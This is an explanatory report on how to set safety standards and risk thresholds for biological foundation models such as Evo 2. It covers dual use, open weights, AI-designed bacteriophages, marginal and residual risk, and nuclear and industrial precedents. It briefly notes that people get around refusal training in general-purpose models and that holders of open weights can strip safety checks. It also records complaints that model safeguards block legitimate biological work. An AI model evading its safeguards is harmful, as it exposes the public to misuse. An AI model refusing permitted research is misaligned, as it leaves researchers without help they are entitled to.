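# Safety Standards and Risk Thresholds for Biological Foundation Models

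## What biological foundation models are and what risk they carry

A biological foundation model is a large AI model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and adaptable to many tasks. It learns much as a chatbot does, but from sequences written in the four letters of DNA or the twenty of proteins. Typically, the model predicts letters that its developers have hidden or cut off in enormous numbers of sequences, so nobody has to label the genes. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) to improve these predictions. By the end, the parameters hold a good deal of information about which sequences occur in working organisms and which do not. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained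 on about nine trillion letters from every domain of life.

Some of these models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, or score how much a mutation is likely to matter. Others generate a new protein that should bind to a chosen target, a gene, or, in the case of Evo 2, stretches of DNA around a million letters long. Both kinds of model produce computer files, not physical material. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, points out that someone still has to synthesise a design and test it before anyone knows whether it works or is dangerous.

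"Biological tool" is the wider term, covering any AI-enabled tool for biological prediction or design, including small programs for a single job. The research group Epoch AI keeps a catalogue that, according to its *Biology AI Models Documentation*, includes models trained on sequences, molecular structures, measured properties of proteins and other molecules, and data about cells. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counted 1,196 models released since September 2024. That count includes research agents and general-purpose systems such as GPT-5. Epoch AI fully reviewed only 72 entries by hand and relied on language models to extract details from papers for the rest. Comparing the count with the 368 models in Epoch AI's June 2025 list does not show growth, because the newer search covered more categories and only later releases. Protein engineering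 and the design of small drug-like molecules make up about half the catalogue. Broad biological foundation models such as Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 share a category with the general-purpose systems, and that category makes up about 13% of the total.

These models are dual use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, and the same prediction can serve both. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020 that predicted 66% of the common mutations later seen in one important part of the COVID-19 virus. A vaccine designer could use that forecast to stay ahead of the virus, but so could someone trying to help the virus evade vaccines.

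A model's pathogen-relevant capability is what it can do that would be useful to someone trying to make or alter a dangerous pathogen. Many biological tools have little of it. How much this capability matters also depends on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of success compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Discussions of uplift often leave out this comparison. Chan and colleagues, for instance, use "uplift" to mean AI doing complex research faster and with less human expertise, without specifying the alternative. The comparison matters because scientists could predict some traits of pathogens before AI, and a model that only matches those methods gives an expert very little uplift.

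### Who builds them, and why so many are open

Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models, according to Epoch AI. Companies are more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI rates as notable, and most of what pharmaceutical firms build in-house is not public. The large academic share makes sense because the models are relatively small. Most models in Epoch AI's catalogue have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion, and the biggest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computation used to train a leading general-purpose model. A lack of good data seems to limit progress more than a lack of computing power.

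Academic groups also tend to release their work publicly. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are released. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue have open weights, 58% come with public code for running them, and 46% come with their training data. Fewer than 4% are available only through an interface that the developer controls.

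The 23% share understates how much the field relies on open models, because many other models are built on a few of them. Researchers made 253 of the 1,196 models by fine-tuning an existing one, or training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The base model already captures general patterns of protein or DNA structure, so a laboratory that wants to predict where a drug will bind, for example, can start from there at a fraction of the cost. ESM-2, an open protein model from Meta, is the base for 58 of these fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is ordinary scientific practice, but it means that the model a developer assessed before release may differ a good deal from the versions in use a year later.

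Some companies are building their best systems on private data and keeping them for their own use, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This may prevent some misuse, but it also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the systems can do.

### Why a sequence model cannot refuse

General-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, work mainly in language and across many subjects. Users write their requests in words, which usually give some indication of what they want. Developers can therefore train the model to decline certain requests, although people find ways around this training.

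A sequence model takes in a string of letters or a molecular structure and returns another string, a structure or a score. The input looks the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. Chan and colleagues write that these models "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request", and conclude that safety has to come from outside the model, through limits on who can obtain it, the exclusion of some data from training, and checks on what people make from its output. Limits on access largely disappear when the weights are open, because the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it from anyone.

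### Wider access and a higher ceiling

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models and biological design tools carry different risks. Language models would mainly widen access to existing knowledge. They can explain and summarise it and help with failed experiments, and past biological weapons efforts had often stalled for lack of such competence. Biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for models trained on biological data that help to design proteins or other agents, would mainly increase the capabilities of experts, who could use them to make things that nobody could make before, possibly including pathogens worse than any in nature.

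The distinction between language models and design tools mattered for policy. A handful of companies made the leading language models and mostly kept control of them, so testing before release and controlled access looked workable. Many scattered groups made design tools and published them openly, so for these Sandbrink put more emphasis on screening orders for synthetic DNA and deterring well-resourced actors. The claim that design tools would raise the ceiling of harm was a forecast, and Sandbrink acknowledged that the tools of 2023 could only produce proteins with fairly simple, single functions.

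Sandbrink also suggested that combining the two would raise the ceiling and put it within reach of many more people. AI agents have gone some way towards this. An agent is a language model connected to software it can operate, so it can plan a task, run programs and act on the results. Teran describes coding agents that successfully run biological design tools from a researcher's plain instructions. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind to approved partners only. It is a model for biology and drug discovery that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein design tools, suggests that the leading models can lower barriers to protein design by finding the information, identifying the right tool and running it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biological agents, notes that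 even language models with no biological specialisation perform strongly on research tasks once they have suitable tools. Chan and colleagues report that Claude has autonomously designed proteins that bind their targets in laboratory tests.

Someone who could not have operated a design tool in 2023 may now be able to have an agent do it. This weakens the old division but does not remove it. Purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on particular tasks, according to Teran, and automated laboratories remain far less flexible than a human researcher. Chan and colleagues find that the uplift measured so far is mostly in digital work, with much less at the laboratory bench. An agent also adds a safeguard that the sequence model lacks, because the agent's language model can refuse requests. This protects only against people who need the agent, since an expert can download an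 open design tool and run it directly.

### What the tools could do in March 2025, and six months later

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed these capabilities on three tasks of increasing difficulty. Existing tools could already design simple biomolecules, including toxins, though the committee expected any resulting harm to stay local. For making an existing pathogen more virulent, tools might capture some specific features, but with serious limitations. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

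The National Academies committee's reasoning centred on data. AlphaFold, the model that predicts protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out over decades and placed in a public database. Researchers can measure and record a protein's shape, but how a virus behaves in a host depends on many interacting parts of both, and the committee found few datasets that link sequence to behaviour. Even for viruses already used to deliver gene therapies, which have unusually good data, designers still needed repeated rounds of laboratory testing. Physical production would also remain a bottleneck however good the model became. The committee concluded that the tools could not then be used to design and build transmissible agents with epidemic or pandemic potential. It expected this to change, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy that would trigger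 new assessments as particular data and capabilities appeared.

In September 2025 a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. According to the Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the team tested 285 designs and 16 worked. Each of the 16 differed from its nearest known natural relative by between 67 and 392 mutations, and one was different enough to count as a new species under some definitions. Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) adds that a few outperformed the natural virus in laboratory tests. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in August 2026 as King, Driscoll and colleagues' *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome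 language models*.

The Academies' conclusion still holds on a strict reading, because it concerned agents that could cause an epidemic, and these phages grew only in harmless laboratory strains of one bacterium. The designers worked from a known natural phage with 11 genes, and about 94% of the designs they tested failed. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the working genomes were evolutionarily close to known ones. They also state that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that proved viable in the laboratory.

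The Academies' March 2025 assessment stated, in its chapter on biological design, that AI had not yet cleared any of the hurdles beyond designing molecules. That was out of date within six months, so a safety standard that treated the assessment as a fixed description of what models can do would already have needed rewriting. No one knows how far away the next step is. Aharony suspects that success rates will climb close to 100% because of general progress in AI, but the Academies' point about missing data is a reason to doubt that the same rate will apply to viruses that infect people.

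### What a strict standard would put at risk

The phage work also shows why people want these models. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a single phage, as they do to antibiotics. The Arc Institute reports that a mixture of the AI-designed phages overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli* against which the natural phage failed completely. This is a laboratory result and a long way from a medicine, but the hope is for treatments that are much harder for bacteria to resist.

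Chan and colleagues describe a protein design model whose proteins bound their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. Aharony cites another model that improved an antibody's binding to new variants of the COVID-19 virus by up to 37 times. The National Academies recommended that US agencies fund AI design of vaccines and other countermeasures, and that the government arrange in advance for rapid access to the tools in an emergency. Chan and colleagues call the defensive and medical value of these models "itself a form of biosecurity". A standard might therefore restrict some capabilities that a health agency would want during an outbreak.

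Restrictions would probably burden small university groups more than large companies. A large company can hire people to handle vetting and paperwork, while a university group that fine-tunes an open model on a small grant may drop the project. Teran's interviewees already complain that safeguards on general-purpose models often block legitimate biological work.

Brian Hie, the Stanford engineer who leads the work on Evo 2, defends keeping the model free and open. According to Stanford, he accepts that bad actors could use modified versions, but argues that natural pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that developers can build safety checks into an AI tool, whereas evolution has none, and that the tools strengthen defences against both natural and man-made threats. The comparison with natural pathogens is persuasive for today's models, but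 it is a weaker argument for open release as a general policy, since later models may be more capable and released weights stay in circulation permanently. The point about safety checks is weaker still, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, including its safety checks.

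## What acceptable residual risk means

Brian Hie argues that Evo 2 should stay open because natural pathogens are easier to obtain, so the model adds little danger. This is one of several ways to argue that a risk is acceptable, and each needs different premises. Safety regulators also have exact terms for these risks, but people discussing AI often use the terms loosely.

### The terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is written for the committees that write international safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general management standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. The broader definition suits an organisation thinking about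 its own plans, but Guide 51's definition fits a standard for biological models better because such a standard is mainly about harm to people outside the organisation.

Guide 51 defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Neither standard defines inherent risk (the risk a model poses before any safeguards) or marginal risk (the risk it adds to what already exists without it). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes marginal risk as a difference from "a chosen baseline", so estimates of it depend heavily on who chooses the baseline.

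Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society" and treats "acceptable" as a synonym. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes the two. In HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), people tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Nobody can tighten the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded, so under HSE's definitions, releasing a model's weights openly comes close to needing a risk that is acceptable rather than just tolerable.

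Residual risk is an estimate of how likely and how severe harm is with safeguards in place, and it can be wrong. ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces ISO's risk vocabulary unchanged, notes that residual risk can include unidentified risk. The estimate also depends on whose safeguards it counts. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. The user of a machine normally reduces the risk further, but a hostile user of an open model may strip out the designer's measures, which could leave the risk higher than it was after the designer's work.

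Calling a risk acceptable is a value judgement. Laboratories can test how well a safeguard works, but no test can establish how many expected deaths a year are acceptable in exchange for new medicines. HSE therefore wrote that final judgements about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who bear the risk.

The separation is incomplete because values also enter the estimate. In its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, HSE pointed out that risk assessments depend on assumptions about what to study and how to value risks against benefits, and that people who reject those assumptions may reject the result. For example, someone has to decide before any calculation whether to count economic collapse as well as deaths.

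### Expected harm, with invented numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a standard formula for each route by which someone might cause harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm from each success

They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences across all the routes. They then apply a multiplier that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's interface and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safety features.

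The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers attempt two biological attacks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. A new model raises the chance of success to 1.5 in 10,000. Its developer then adds safeguards that cut attackers' effective access, meaning the use they can make of the model, by 80%.

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
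|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 1.5 in 10,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Model with safeguards | 1.1 in 10,000 | 22 | 2 |

The safeguards can reduce only the 10 added deaths, since attackers do not need the model to cause the other 20. A developer could truthfully describe the result as an 80% reduction in added deaths, a 10% increase over the original 20, or 2 extra deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends the absolute figure, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

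The example also assumes a fixed number of attempts, which understates the risk the model adds. If easier access led a third attacker to try each year, the model without safeguards would raise the total to 45 expected deaths, adding 25 rather than 10.

### Two risks with the same average

In this example, an expected 20 deaths a year means that nobody dies in almost every year, and about once in 5,000 years 100,000 people do. Suppose the chance of success were 100 times smaller, at one in a million, and the deaths 100 times greater, at 10 million. Two attempts a year would still give 20 expected deaths a year, and the model with safeguards would still add 2. Many people would judge this second case to be worse, even though the disaster would come only about once in 500,000 years.

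Part of the explanation is that deaths are an incomplete measure, since losing 10 million people could also overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause further harm. Another part is that people distrust the tiny probability. HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences. If the one-in-a-million figure were wrong by a factor of 100, expected deaths would be either 2,000 or 0.2 a year, depending on the direction of the error. Someone who thought the two errors equally likely should expect about 1,000 deaths a year, not 20. The same error is less plausible in the first case, because a true chance of 1 in 100 would produce a disaster about every 50 years, and people would probably have noticed.

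There is also aversion to large disasters. HSE assumes that society dislikes one accident killing 10 people more than 10 accidents killing one each, partly because a large accident destroys confidence in the institutions meant to prevent it. Someone who counts every life equally can object that money spent on avoiding one large disaster might have prevented more deaths in small ones. The objection is coherent, but some regulators have rejected it. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit under which the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, so a disaster that kills 100 times as many people has to be 10,000 times rarer. The second case is only 100 times rarer than the first, so if the first just met the limit, the second would exceed it by a factor of 100.

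A biological standard that states only an expected number of deaths would treat a likely small accident and an unlikely catastrophe as equal if their expected deaths were the same. Regulators in other fields more often set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity, so the limit can be stricter for worse disasters.

### A fixed limit, and a thousand models

The simplest reason to accept a residual risk is that it falls below a numerical limit agreed in advance. This works only if a body with the authority to set the limit has done so, and if the risk estimate is good enough to compare with it. A company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the limit beforehand makes it harder to rationalize that conclusion.

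The risk estimate is the weak point. It relies on modelling and expert opinion because there are few past incidents, and a firm limit gives developers a reason to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or require developers to bring in outside assessors and ask different people about different steps in the estimate. This would make the total harder to manipulate, but it would help less with the lack of data, which independent assessors can share.

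Even if every estimate were perfect, the risks from separate models would add up. Suppose the limit is 2 expected deaths a year for each model, which the model in the example just meets. If a thousand models each add 2, the total is 2,000 expected deaths a year, even though every developer has complied. To keep the total at 2, the limit for each model would have to be 0.002, or one expected death every 500 years, which no foreseeable test could verify. A thousand models is a plausible number, since Epoch AI's catalogue of recent biological models has 1,196 entries.

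Simple addition may give a total that is too high or too low. If all thousand models offer the same help, an attacker needs only one of them, and the total could be close to 2. If they help with different stages, the effects can multiply. Anterola and colleagues assume this for cyberattacks in which every stage has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Two models that each multiply a different stage's chance by 1.5 would together multiply the overall chance by 2.25. In the example, this would raise expected deaths from 20 to 45, an increase of 25, although each model alone would add only 10.

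A risk limit for each model therefore needs to be accompanied by a limit on the total across models, and someone must be able to see enough of the models to track that total. HSE similarly expects a single company to assess the "full picture" across its whole system, not each hazard or location in isolation. Dividing the total equally would leave part of it unused, because many biological tools have little pathogen-relevant capability and would use none of their share. It would make more sense to exempt those tools and divide the allowance among the few models that could pose a meaningful risk.

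### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whether the people creating it could reasonably do more to reduce it. A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, when the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court said the risk should be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. This method assumes that people can list the available safeguards and roughly compare what they require with what they prevent. It also assumes that whoever creates the risk should keep reducing it well past the point where the burden equals the benefit.

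HSE has no formula for "gross" disproportion, but it expects more spending as the risk rises. If a standard for biological models adopted HSE's rules, a university group on a small grant would get no more leniency than a pharmaceutical firm, because HSE does not consider a company's ability to pay. A developer also could not defend an open release by pointing out that everyone else publishes their weights, because HSE does not assume that a universal practice in an industry is good practice.

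A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be enormous. If no safeguard survives the release of a model's weights, a developer could say that nothing more was practicable and publish a very dangerous model. HSE closes this gap in the ALARP test by refusing some risks altogether, whatever it would cost to reduce them. A regulator could also ask whether keeping the weights private was practicable. Under its guidance, HSE cannot reject a design if the essence of an undertaking depends on it, and an open-science project might claim that openness is its essence. HSE expects such cases to be rare, and a regulator could reply that managed access, which varies users' access according to who they are and what they need, would preserve most of the science.

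### Little added to existing risk

Hie's comparison with natural pathogens is an example of a third kind of argument, that a developer should answer only for the risk a model adds to a danger that would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues think limits should usually apply to this marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add.

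Hie's version needs one correction, because a model can add substantial risk even if nature is more dangerous. In the invented example, the unaided risk is twice the model's contribution, but the model still adds 10 deaths a year before safeguards.

The argument also fails over a series of models if the baseline moves. Suppose a standard lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk that exists at its release. If each adds the full 10%, the first raises expected deaths from 20 to 22, the second to 24.2, and the eighth to about 43. The twenty-fifth raises them to about 217, nearly eleven times the original 20, even though every developer has met the standard. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this a "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers are inconsistent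 about which baseline they use in their safety policies, and recommends that they state it.

The obvious solution is to fix the baseline at a date before modern AI. If the baseline stays at 20 and all models together are allowed to add 10%, the first model would use up the whole allowance and the second would fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed baselines could disadvantage careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real problem, because once an equally capable open model is available, refusing a second one may prevent very little harm.

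The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". A commenter replied that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The post's author disagreed, and the arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The total chance is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each can therefore claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, even though the disaster is almost certain.

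Biological models could follow this pattern. If three groups publish models that can do the same dangerous task, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve almost nothing. Under a moving baseline, only the first group to publish has to justify its release, because later groups can point to that release. The baseline also tends to rise with each release, because nobody can recall open weights. Koessler and colleagues also worry about developers counting releases they only expect from rivals toward the baseline, since each developer could then justify its own reckless behaviour by predicting the same from the others.

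A developer can therefore reasonably defend a model by arguing that it adds little risk only if that risk is measured against a fixed baseline and counted toward a total shared across developers. Without these, the argument is the weakest of the four grounds for accepting residual risk. It is also the easiest to use, because a newer, riskier model from another developer always makes the added risk look smaller.

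### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The last ground is that a model does more good than harm. It assumes that people can compare the two on one scale, and that the benefits depend on the form of release. The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year an open model adds 10 expected deaths and helps produce medicines that save 50 people, a net gain of 40. If managed access would add only 2 deaths and still save 45 people, the net gain would be 43. A fair assessment therefore compares an open release with the best restricted release, not just with having no model.

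Risks and benefits are hard to measure on the same scale. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimate how much benefit would justify a given risk of death, using airline revenue as a measure of aviation's value to society. Using revenue this way could be badly misleading in biology, because fundamental discoveries may earn their discoverers nothing.

An even harder objection is about fairness. The people who benefit may not be the people in danger, and those in danger may never have agreed to it. HSE gives the example of a dam, which imposes a risk on people living nearby while the benefits go to people further away. A pandemic would spread the danger much more widely, to countries with no access to the medicines and no say in the model's release. HSE says society has to settle such questions as it settles other large redistributions, through public discussion, representative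 institutions and the courts. That works within one country, but it is less convincing for a risk that crosses every border, because no institution represents everyone exposed.

A partial remedy is to consider benefits when setting a risk limit but not when applying it. Koessler and colleagues read regulators' existing guidance this way. A health agency could then argue for a looser limit on vaccine design tools in general, but an individual developer could not cite a hoped-for cure to justify exceeding it.

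### Risk limits behind capability limits

In a 2024 paper on the most capable general-purpose models, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found no company that seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They recommend that companies set such limits, known as risk thresholds, but not yet base release decisions on them alone. After choosing a risk threshold, a company would map how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm and find the level of ability at which the estimated risk crosses the threshold. That level becomes a capability threshold, and reaching it triggers safeguards. Everyday decisions would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because testing what a model can do is much less uncertain than estimating how many people it might kill.

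In the invented example, the risk threshold might be 2 added deaths a year. A model adds that many when it raises an attacker's chance to 1.1 in 10,000, so the company would look for the test result that corresponds to that chance. Any model past that point would need safeguards. If a model raised the chance to 1.5 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to remove at least 80% of attackers' effective access.

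This still depends on the unreliable estimate, which is less visible inside the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability thresholds alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. If a company also compares a risk estimate directly with its risk threshold, exceeding the threshold might mean notifying the board or a regulator, or running more tests, without automatically stopping the release. They would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved. They also say that regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because the harm falls mostly on people outside the company and regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

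They say a threshold has to specify the period, place and kind of causation that count, which is especially relevant to biology. A 12-month period would fit company planning, but it would exclude a biological weapon that might take several years to develop. The territory may have to be the whole world. They also recommend a larger margin of safety for severe and irreversible harm.

The part of the scheme that involves mapping routes to harm fits biological foundation models poorly, because most university laboratories lack the staff to do it. A public body would probably have to do the analysis for them, once for a whole class of models, and publish the resulting capability thresholds.

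### Accidents by well-meaning users

The international definitions cover accidental harm as well as the deliberate attacks that most discussion of AI and biology is about. ISO/IEC defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, without mentioning intent. It tells the drafters of standards to consider both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples of users to consider are children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The definition of misuse fits a careless researcher better than a terrorist, although it is broad enough to cover both.

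Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (GovAI, August 2026) that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents are a well-documented source of harm, and AI may lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be hobbyists, newcomers or people in under-resourced laboratories who work in what Sudarshan and Hersman call a gray zone, at the edge of normal safety rules or outside them. Accidents are more frequent than deliberate misuse but usually less severe.

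The same formula applies to accidents. As an invented example, suppose a model leads to 20,000 extra experiments a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 people. That adds 2 expected deaths a year, as many as the attacks add after safeguards, so the model's residual risk is 4 expected deaths a year. Checks meant to keep attackers out would barely reduce the deaths from accidents, because well-meaning users pass the checks.

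Koessler and colleagues suggest including harm that comes directly from the model's use and would not have happened without it. Accidents during experiments that the model made possible would usually qualify. Counting them in the estimate does not decide whether the developer or the laboratory should pay for them. Ordinary laboratory accidents that would have happened anyway would not count, and if the model made some experiments safer, the estimate should subtract the harm prevented.

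Judging the two kinds of harm differently may still be reasonable. HSE notes that people tolerate risks imposed by others far less than risks they choose. A researcher who knowingly works with a pathogen has accepted some danger, but the neighbours have not, so an accident that could spread beyond the laboratory deserves much the same treatment as an attack of the same size.

Counting accidents also changes which safeguards look worthwhile. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that some safeguards cover both misuse and legitimate research while others cover only one. Sudarshan and Hersman propose requiring users of high-risk models to have a biosafety certificate, or a similar assurance, before they get managed access. A standard that counted only attacks would undervalue that requirement, since much of its benefit would come from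 preventing accidents.

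## Numerical risk limits in nuclear power, industry and aviation

Nuclear, industrial and aviation regulators have used clear risk limits for decades, unlike the AI companies that Koessler and colleagues looked at. People in each field first had to choose what to compare the risk with, then find a way to show that a plant or aircraft met the limit.

### American reactors and a thousandth of everyday risk

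The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. For two decades regulators relied on cautious design and several layers of defence, without quantifying the remaining risk. No method for calculating that risk existed until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

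After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, an advisory committee urged NRC to set numerical goals, and drafted a trial set in 1980. NRC held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and universities, published a proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. It has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
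- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for newer reactors converts these into annual risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The NRC judged 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have "no special concern", and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

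Nobody can observe a neighbour's 1-in-2-million risk, so NRC staff mostly work with events inside the plant. Their benchmark for severe damage to the reactor core is less than 1 in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. For a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate, it is 1 in 100,000. Staff used existing risk studies to work out that this level would meet the prompt-death objective. The 1986 policy had suggested an earlier benchmark, a limit of 1 in a million on any "large release", and staff spent years trying to define the term. They concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and NRC abandoned the effort in 1993.

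To estimate these frequencies, engineers list everything that could start an accident and trace what would have to fail next. A real plant has many thousands of these sequences. HSE, the British regulator, gives a simplified example in which the main water pumps fail once in 100 years and the automatic shutdown fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Both should then fail together about once in 10 million years. Multiplying the two figures works only if no single event can cause both failures. A power cut could disable two electric pumps at once, so an assessor may insist that one of them run on steam.

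NRC does not license a reactor just because it meets the numerical safety goals. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and that the agency should use the goals to test whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. A plant that exceeds the core-damage or early-release benchmark can keep operating, but if its owner uses risk estimates to justify a proposed change, NRC expects the change to reduce that risk or leave it unchanged.

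The policy statement has not changed since 1986, although NRC has become more flexible about how applicants show that new reactors are safe. An optional licensing framework took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. An edit to the draft framework had removed the health objectives because NRC policy applies them generically, not to individual plants. In its response to comments, NRC (2026) calls the health objectives one acceptable approach, lets applicants propose their own measures of risk, and states that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'". One commenter objected that this made the requirement subjective.

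### British limits and the band between them

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into Britain's proposed Sizewell B nuclear station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged safety. HSE published the guidelines in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992 after a second inquiry had examined them.

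HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to industry in general. In all but exceptional cases, HSE considers a yearly risk of death unacceptable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It tolerates risks between these levels if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

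The limit for workers is close to the death rate HSE gives for high-risk groups in industries such as mining. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. It justified the 1-in-a-million figure by comparing it with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and with the risks people accept from gas and electricity at home.

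HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 14,600 workers in mining and quarrying died at work, well below the 1-in-1,000 limit, so the ALARP test has most of the practical effect. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, requires more proof when the risk is higher. In the middle band, a company has to make a case specific to its site, with more detail as the risk rises. In the lowest band, it can usually rely on up-to-date codes and good practice. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

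Even a risk below the lowest limit can lead to enforcement. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, but HSE took firm action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks.

### Curves for large death tolls

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people a single accident might kill. Regulators can add a societal-risk curve, also called an FN-curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). The limit is a line on this graph, and the frequency it allows falls as the death toll rises.

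HSE fixes one point on the line by setting a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site. It considers any higher frequency intolerable. The figure came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations threatened the surrounding population. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE then based its general limit on that level of risk.

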